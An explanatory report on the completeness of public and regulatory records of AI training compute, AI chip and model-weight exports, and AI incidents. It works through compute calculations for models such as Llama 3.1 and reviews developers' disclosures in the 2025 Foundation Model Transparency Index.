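# How complete are reports of AI training compute, model exports and AI incidents?

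## What is reported about AI, to whom, and what completeness means

Governments and the public learn about advanced artificial intelligence largely from three kinds of records. Developers state, or decline to state, how much computation they used to train a model. Exporters file declarations and licence applications when chips, servers and some software leave a country. Companies, users and journalists describe cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. All three kinds of records are incomplete, because some information is not required to be reported, some is required but not reported, and some goes to a government office that keeps it confidential.

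Each kind of record has its own purpose. Training compute figures help decide who has legal duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using them as an initial filter, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and a regulator can then look harder at the few models above a set threshold. Export records help enforce export controls. US exporters file most declarations before the goods leave, so customs officers have a chance to identify and seize suspicious shipments. Incident records help people learn from failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses that include preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance.

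### Training compute and model weights

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers arranged in a particular structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts these numbers, which are called parameters or *model weights*. Anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file and, with suitable hardware, run the model. The main product of a very expensive training run can therefore leave a building or a country without a physical shipment. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download.

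*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that level would take about 53,000 A100s a full week at their rated speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain that speed.

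A limit of this kind is a *compute threshold*. It is only as clear as the method for counting compute, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method. They would include only the main training run. A recital of the EU Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so two developers can truthfully report different quantities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, asks for clear measurement standards in *Measuring Training Compute* and treats compute as a stand-in for capability until better measures mature. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models above a threshold may pose little danger and some below it may pose a good deal.

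### Exports of goods, files and services

In everyday speech, an export can be a good, such as a server full of AI chips, or a file, such as model weights sent over a network. It can also be a service, where a customer abroad pays to use chips or a model that stay where they are. Official definitions differ in which of these they cover.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, defines exports broadly. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export is any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes sending a file abroad. Showing certain technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a "deemed export". Published information and software are outside the controls under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. This exclusion matters for open-weight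 models. An item inside the controls needs a licence only where a further rule requires one.

Trade statistics use a narrower definition of exports. UN guidelines for merchandise trade statistics recommend counting goods that physically enter or leave a country's territory and so add to or subtract from its stock of material resources. In the US, eCFR's *Subpart A—General Requirements* also has exporters file declarations for physical goods and excludes "electronic transmissions and intangible transfers". A separate eCFR provision exempts technology and software that need no export licence, apart from mass-market software. Unpublished weights sent abroad over the internet are therefore missing from the trade statistics, even though they are an export under BIS's definition.

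Services have been harder to classify. As recently as January 2026, BIS did not consider the sale of cloud computing to be an export, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country that it could not have bought. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to bring remote access closer into line with its controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new licence requirement still applies to hardware, and exporters need a licence when they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how the data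 centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The paperwork therefore covers licence applications and customer checks, but not how much computing foreign customers use.

### AI incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed definitions that distinguish actual harm from potential harm. Its article *Name it to tame it* describes an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could have led to such harm is an *AI hazard*. If a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the event would be an incident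 if the patient took it and fell ill, but a hazard if a nurse caught the mistake first.

Other definitions of an AI incident often cover actual harm, potential harm or both. In the broad sense, the term means any event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* deliberately leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. That flexibility probably made agreement easier, but incident totals from two countries, or two databases, may differ only because their compilers defined incidents differently. To reduce this problem, a later OECD paper, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, gives countries a shared format for reports while letting each decide how to respond.

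### The public, the regulator and the statistical agency

A fact can be reported in full to one recipient while others know nothing about it. The three most important recipients are the public, a regulator that keeps the report confidential, and a statistical agency that publishes only totals.

When a US company ships AI servers to a buyer abroad, it files an electronic declaration that covers the goods, their value, the recipient and the country where, as far as the company knows, the buyer will use them. eCFR's *Subpart G—General Administrative Provisions* makes that declaration confidential. Customs officers and the State Department may use it to enforce export controls, and the Census Bureau uses it to compile statistics that give totals rather than individual shipments. The company is not allowed to give its own official filing to a state government, a foreign government or a researcher.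 The Census Bureau sometimes withholds totals too, and in 2009 it began suppressing export figures for certain aircraft-related product codes. Some shipment information may still become public through ocean cargo manifests, although a shipper can ask for its name and address to stay confidential.

With training compute too, regulators may hold information that the public can't see. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose to the public. The average was 40 out of 100, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute. The researchers found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba quite opaque about their practices, even though all three had released open-weight models. The scores cover only public disclosure, so they don't show how much a company has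 told regulators.

Regulators often know less than the public about AI incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that the government typically learns of AI failures when the media write about them.

### Completeness and its missing denominator

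The *completeness* of a record is a fraction:

completeness = relevant facts or events in the record ÷ all relevant facts or events

Completeness is the fraction of what really happened that was reported. The numerator is usually easy to find, because someone can count the entries. The denominator is harder because it includes whatever nobody recorded. The Census Bureau, for instance, has named undocumented shipments, which nobody can count from the documents, among the most significant sources of error in its trade data.

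Occasionally researchers know the denominator because someone fixed it in advance. The Stanford-led team chose 13 companies and found that 10 disclosed none of the key information on energy use, carbon emissions or water. The result is firm for those 13 companies, but it does not cover developers that the team left out. Most questions about AI have no such list. A catalogue of released models omits models that developers trained but did not release, and a database of news stories omits failures that no journalist heard about. Researchers then have to estimate the total, for example from the overlap between separately compiled lists of incidents.

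A second denominator, exposure, often gets mixed up with this one. Exposure means how much people use a technology, which for aviation can be measured in miles flown. Sean McGregor, who launched the open-source AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government collects accidents and knows how safe flying is "on a per mile basis". A safety rate for AI would need both a fairly complete count of incidents and a measure of use, because a long list of incidents may mean that a system is dangerous or only that many people use it. The Stanford-led team found that companies disclose little about how people use their models.

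How complete a record needs to be depends on its purpose. A safety engineer can learn a lot from a partial collection of failures, as long as the missing ones are not very different in kind. For export enforcement, even a small gap can matter. If exporters declare 99% of shipments correctly and the smuggled chips are in the other 1%, the record is nearly complete but omits the shipments that enforcement is mainly meant to catch.

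### Classification gaps and reporting gaps

A fact can be missing from a record for two reasons, which call for different remedies. A *classification gap* is a fact or event that no reporting category covers. A *reporting gap* is one that a category covers but that is reported late, wrongly or not at all.

Suppose that 100 harmful AI events occur in a country in one year. The law requires companies to report certain types of event, and 60 of the 100 are of those types. Companies report 45 of those 60 to the regulator, which publishes 15 of the reports and keeps the rest confidential.

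| Stage (invented figures) | Events | Share of all 100 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occur | 100 | 100% | none |
| Fit a legal category | 60 | 60% | 40, the classification gap |
| Reach the regulator | 45 | 45% | 15, the reporting gap |
| Become public | 15 | 15% | 30, kept confidential |

The category covers 60 of the 100 events that happened. Companies reported 45 of the 60 they had to report, so compliance is 75%, and the regulator sees 45% of all events. The public sees 15%. An official who cites the 75% and a critic who cites the 15% are both right, because the first figure measures compliance and the second measures how much of what happened the public sees.

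Inspections and fines can recover at most the 15 events that companies should have reported and did not, so even perfect enforcement would inform the regulator of only 60 events out of 100. Legislators would have to widen the reporting category for the regulator to learn of the other 40, and the regulator would have to publish more for the public to learn of the 30 confidential cases. A real regulator would hold 45 reports but would not know that 60 events were reportable or that 100 had occurred, so it could not calculate the compliance rate without evidence from outside the reports.

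Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If every company complied the following year, reports would rise by a third, from 45 to 60, even if the number of harmful events stayed the same. The same caution applies to the Bloomberg Government article's report that AI incidents recorded in an OECD database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. The OECD builds its incident monitor from public sources, so we cannot tell from the count alone whether the rise reflects more failures, more people using AI or more press attention.

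Whether a gap is one of classification or reporting also depends on the record. US trade statistics exclude electronic transmissions, so the absence of model weights sent abroad over a network is a classification gap. If the same transfer needed an export licence and the sender never applied for one, its absence from the export-control record would be a reporting gap.

Closing a classification gap also has drawbacks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in the same article that sweeping incident-reporting requirements would burden developers and collect information of little use. He preferred a focus on critical incidents, and also thought that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie expects the opposite, reasoning that a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned could show a court evidence of due diligence. Her proposal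 would make reporting mandatory for the most serious events, such as deaths and disruptions of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses. That is a reasonable compromise on burden, but the count of near misses would depend on which companies chose to report them.

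## How training compute is calculated

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The *parameter method* multiplies the number of operations the model needs for each piece of training data by the number of pieces. The *hardware method* multiplies the number of operations the chips could have performed by the share they actually performed. A large gap between the two results suggests that one of the inputs is wrong.

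Meta published almost everything needed for both methods when it released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model, in July 2024, so readers can check the arithmetic.

### Counting from parameters and data

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each training token, the computer does a *forward pass*, which runs the token through the model to predict the next one. It then does a *backward pass*, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and how to adjust it.

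In the forward pass the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Two of its four operations carry the error back to earlier parts of the model, and the other two calculate the adjustment to the parameter itself. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

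training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta publishes the same total, so it probably used this formula.

The formula leaves out *attention*, the operation in which a language model compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Meta trained mostly on stretches of about 8,000 tokens and used much longer ones for only about 5% of the data. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite accounts for text length and comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the formula gives. The shortfall would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

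### Counting from chips and time

The hardware method needs four inputs:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training. Chips lose time while data moves through their memory and while some calculations wait for others to finish.

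Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. (The card's total of 39.3 million also covers two smaller models.) NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta measured its utilisation. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, so 40% is a reasonable middle value:

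(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method gives 16% more than the parameter method. Attention accounts for a bit less than half of the difference, and lost time probably accounts for most of the rest. Meta had 466 interruptions during one 54-day period, and useful training took up a little more than 90% of the elapsed time over the whole run. The utilisation figures describe chips that are busy training, while the chip-hours probably include some time when they were not. With the 41% utilisation Meta measured on 16,384 chips, and 90% useful time, the hardware method gives 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost exactly what the parameter method gives when it includes attention. The match is partly luck, because the inputs are rounded, but no large discrepancy remains.

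Wrong assumptions cause larger errors than rounding. The H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, so anyone who assumed that Meta trained in 8 bits would get 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Guessing utilisation is just as risky. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a worked example for an unnamed language model with one billion parameters. The Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the parameter method, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's examples. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or the hours included other work.

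Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to try both, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that regulators ask for both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for Llama is 4.1 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers choose their method.

The choice of calculation method affects what a company has to reveal. Anyone checking a figure based on parameter count needs the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies often keep secret. The number of chips and their running time are usually less sensitive, and a cloud provider may be able to confirm them. But when different kinds of work run on the same hardware, they are hard to tell apart in the chip logs.

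### The trap in mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 405B is a *dense* model, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. The formula should include only the *active* parameters, which are those used to process a given token.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has a similar structure.

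| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP if total parameters are used by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Counting all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, rather than only those each token uses, inflates the compute estimate about 31 times for Trinity Large and about 18 times for DeepSeek-V3. It also moves both models from below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to well above it. The mistake is easy to make because the European Commission defines the formula using the "total number of model parameters". The Commission restricts the formula to dense models, for which this is correct, but a reader who copies it without the restriction will greatly overestimate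 a mixture-of-experts model's compute. The hardware method avoids the problem, since chips run no calculations on parameters that a token skips.

### What counts as training

Both formulas give the compute used for a piece of work, but someone still has to decide which work to include. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities when judging whether it poses systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

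| Work | Does it count toward the EU's systemic-risk total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a very large dataset | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by the developer, before or after release | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples that the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
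| Earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that the stage of fine-tuning that uses example answers added about 1% to Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, they estimate that all training after pre-training made up about 20% of the total.

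Much of that newer work is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that score well. Making the attempts can take far more computation than updating the model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but the attempts clearly contribute to the model's capabilities, so the general rule should cover them.

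**Synthetic data** is training data that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1, it typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best.

Generating training data can take a lot of compute even though each token needs only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer uses a 405-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps 1 trillion. Generating all 10 trillion takes about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a new model of the same size on the trillion it kept takes 2.4 × 10^24.

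Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because other developers can reuse the data and an auditor may not be able to tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the recital to the AI Act supports counting this compute. The Commission's guidelines follow the recital for private synthetic data but exempt public synthetic data, which developers may be unable to distinguish from other public text. As the guidelines are worded, a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing synthetic data it had generated.

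In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, although any private text the teacher generates for the student still counts as synthetic data. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore learn from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and remain well below the EU threshold. This exclusion probably weakens the link between a model's reported compute and its abilities more than any other exclusion does.

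If a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, into one, the Commission's text implies a total of 10^26 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models assembled this way, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP. They argue that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

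**Failed runs.** The Commission excludes exploratory projects and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. It does not say how to treat a main run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy. Such crashes usually waste little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures about every three hours reduced Llama 3.1's utilisation by roughly 1%.

The compute a developer uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward that model's total. If an unrelated company fine-tunes the model, the European Commission instead compares the company's compute with that of the original model. As a rule of thumb, a company that uses more than a third of the original amount becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion more training tokens. A company that cannot find out or estimate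 the original amount uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

US rules are shorter than the EU's and set a higher threshold. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reporting at 10^26 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure and counts both integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law's definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation and sets no margin of error, so a developer that uses a lot of synthetic data could reasonably report different totals to the EU and California.

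### How much error the EU accepts

Developers often have to estimate compute before training has finished. The European Commission asks them to report it to two significant figures, document their assumptions and uncertainties, and be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure.

The two results for Llama 3.1 differ by 16%. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of 40%. Such gaps matter most near a threshold. A developer that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 is at nearly four times the threshold, so neither the choice of method nor an error of this size would put it below.

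### How outsiders estimate undisclosed figures

When a developer publishes no total, outsiders use the same formulas and guess the missing inputs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems that records training compute, parameters, dataset size and hardware. It also tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and estimates how many chips the leading developers use. Researchers can use this evidence to set an upper limit on the size of a training run, but not to determine how much of a company's hardware was used to train a particular model.

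OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its training compute, and estimates from public information span a wide range. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips. They also give typical ranges for large training runs of two to four months and 20% to 60% utilisation. At the A100's rated 312 trillion operations per second, these inputs give between 8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider could not tell from this information alone whether GPT-4 was above or below it.

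We can test the same approach on Llama 3.1 405B by supposing Meta had disclosed only that it used 16,384 H100s. This gives an estimate of between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is close to the range's geometric midpoint, 4.1 × 10^25, but the top of the range is about six times the bottom.

Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, because larger training runs tend to produce better scores. This approach needs no confidential information, but it may overestimate the compute if the model scored well because of better data or better training techniques.

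Published checks on accuracy are encouraging but limited. Earlier research cited by Erben and colleagues found that the parameter and hardware methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some inputs. But both estimates could still be wrong, especially if they share a mistaken assumption. A better test would compare a developer's disclosed figure with estimates published before the disclosure.

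Estimates of the overall trend are more precise than those for single models because individual errors partly cancel out. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. It estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases 50-fold in less than two and a half years. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Exceeding it is therefore much less informative about a model now than when legislators chose the number in 2023.

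### Why the total says less about capability than it used to

Training compute became a popular measure because larger training runs reliably made models better at predicting text. That relationship still holds for pre-training, but a small amount of well-chosen fine-tuning can now change a model noticeably. Erben and colleagues describe one fine-tuning stage for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama. It used pairs of answers in which another AI model had rated one as more useful than the other. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. In another experiment they cite, fine-tuning that used about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%.

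The training total leaves out computation done after training, which is a bigger problem. Running a model is called *inference*, and developers can improve the answers by using more computation at this stage. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make many attempts and another program can pick the best. The weights and the training total stay the same, even though one user may get much better results than another from the same model.

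A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. Making 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each takes 1,000 times as much. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and inference takes two, so a dense model's total inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 47 trillion tokens across all its users.

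Ansari argues that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold difference would put the second model far below the EU threshold. Ansari also says developers can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing one. The Commission's rules partly address these methods by counting the compute used to produce reused weights, but they do not count the compute customers later use to run the model.

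Erben and colleagues accept that inference weakens the link between training compute and capability, but still consider training compute the best proxy available before a model is released. They think computation by downstream users falls outside the purpose of a threshold aimed at developers, who cannot know in advance how much each customer will use. They would, however, count the computation when a developer uses the same techniques during training. This divides responsibility sensibly, but a regulator who wants to know what a model can do also has to ask how much computation it was given when it was tested.

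## What developers publish about training compute

Few leading developers publish the training compute of their main models. The most detailed evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the December 2025 scores for 13 companies mentioned earlier. A *foundation model* is a large model that many different products can be built on. The 2025 edition of the index is the third and the latest on the project's website.

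### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about its flagship model. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release. A company earns one point for each fact it has made public in enough detail, so publishing its terms of use counts as much as publishing its training compute.

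The team contacted 23 companies. Seven of them (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) submitted reports on their own practices. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent that often found material they had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

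The scores therefore partly measure how much effort a company put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not, in part because they could publish facts that outsiders could not have found. The other ten companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Baidu, did not take part and have no score.

### Why the average fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The test became stricter in 2025, so growing secrecy doesn't explain all of the fall. The team kept 9 of the 100 indicators the same, adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55 new ones. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

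The set of companies also changed, which had a larger effect. Nine companies have scores for both years, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the overall average therefore came from scoring different companies. The remaining six points reflect both stricter questions and companies disclosing less than before.

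What individual companies did is better evidence of declining openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. In 2024 Meta disclosed how many chips it had used, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI notes that the company published no technical report for Llama 4. IBM's score, however, rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history.

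### The nine compute indicators

Nine of the 100 indicators concern compute. The team changed this group less than most, mainly to separate the final training run from the research before it. The main indicator requires only that a company give its total compute to one significant figure and explain how it measured this.

Wan and colleagues state some of the counts below. The others follow from their company scores, assuming Meta earned its two points for naming its provider and reporting its emissions.

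| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it (of 13) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Compute including research and experiments | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Duration of the final run | 3 | IBM, Writer, DeepSeek |
| Type and number of chips | 4 | IBM, Writer, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs |
| Compute provider | 9 | All except Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI |
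| Energy used | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions | 3 | IBM, Writer, Meta |
| Water used | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| How the company divides compute among its teams | 3 | IBM, Writer, DeepSeek |

The 13 companies earned 30 of the 117 available points, including 18 earned by IBM and Writer. The other 11 companies earned 12 of their 99 available points, and seven of those points were for naming a compute provider. A company such as Google or Amazon, which trains models in its own data centres, can earn that point easily. Some points may not represent a published number, because the index generally gives credit to a company that names a supplier as the holder of the information or explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

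Compute thresholds are probably not aimed at the two companies that publish a total. Writer says its model cost $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $6 million buys about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models thought to have used the most.

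Meta gave no total in FLOP for Llama 4, but its model card reports 7.38 million H100-hours of pre-training, about 5.0 million for the Scout model and 2.38 million for Maverick. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that comes to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 3.4 × 10^24 for Maverick, so pre-training alone probably left both below the EU threshold. The hours don't cover fine-tuning or generating private synthetic data, which the EU also counts, so outsiders can't calculate the legal total.

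### AI21 Labs stops publishing its total

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it trained its Jurassic-2 model with 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP. It also gave ranges for energy use and carbon emissions. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists a training dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 the company reported on a newer model, Jamba 1.6, but Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* lists the final run's compute, the compute including research, and the duration of training as "Not Disclosed".

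AI21 gave no training compute figure for its new product, though it did not retract the older one. Over time, such omissions affect the public record in much the same way as retractions. The company still came third overall with 66 points, so a high score on the index is weak evidence that a company publishes its training compute.

AI21's other answers still allow a rough check of whether Jamba 1.6 reached the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company said it used about 1,500 processors, about 60% from Nvidia and the rest from Google. Even if all 1,500 had been H100s running at 40% utilisation, training would have taken about 195 days to reach the threshold. The larger version of Jamba 1.6 has 94 billion active parameters, so by the parameter method, reaching the threshold would have required nearly 18 trillion training tokens, about 15 times as many as Jurassic-2 used. Jamba 1.6 was therefore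 probably below the threshold. This kind of check is impossible if a developer withholds its chip count, training time, parameters and data.

### What the index asks about incidents

Two further indicators cover whether a company discloses major security incidents involving its model and cases of misuse. They belong to a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, in which companies earned 43% of the points on average. IBM earned all seven points, so it satisfied both incident indicators, and Writer earned six, so it satisfied at least one. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The group scores don't show whether the other seven companies satisfied either incident indicator.

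A point here shows that a company has some practice of disclosing incidents. The researchers had no independent list of incidents to compare with, so the point doesn't measure what share of its incidents the company discloses.

### What the largest developers no longer publish

The AI Index, a separate annual survey, covers more models in less detail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had fully open-source code.

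Apart from the code, these are inputs to the parameter and hardware methods. If a developer withholds them as well as the total, outsiders cannot use either method unless they find the inputs elsewhere.

Missing figures can also distort trends. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that these counts probably understate actual growth because some of the largest developers have stopped reporting. It adds that the recent comparison in which American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones can't be fully substantiated without direct reports from US developers.

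### How far Epoch AI's database fills the gap

The AI Index takes its model data from Epoch AI, so the two are not independent sources. Epoch AI's database contained 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to *Inclusion*. Coverage is best for language and vision models developed since 2018, and weaker for specialised fields such as audio generation. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI favours the version that used the most compute.

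According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, staff copy each compute figure in the database from a publication where they can and otherwise estimate it. The coverage figures don't separate the two, so the size of the database doesn't show how many developers report their compute. Finding that share would require going through the notes on individual models. The online charts also leave out models for which Epoch AI has no estimate to plot, which makes the record look more complete than it is.

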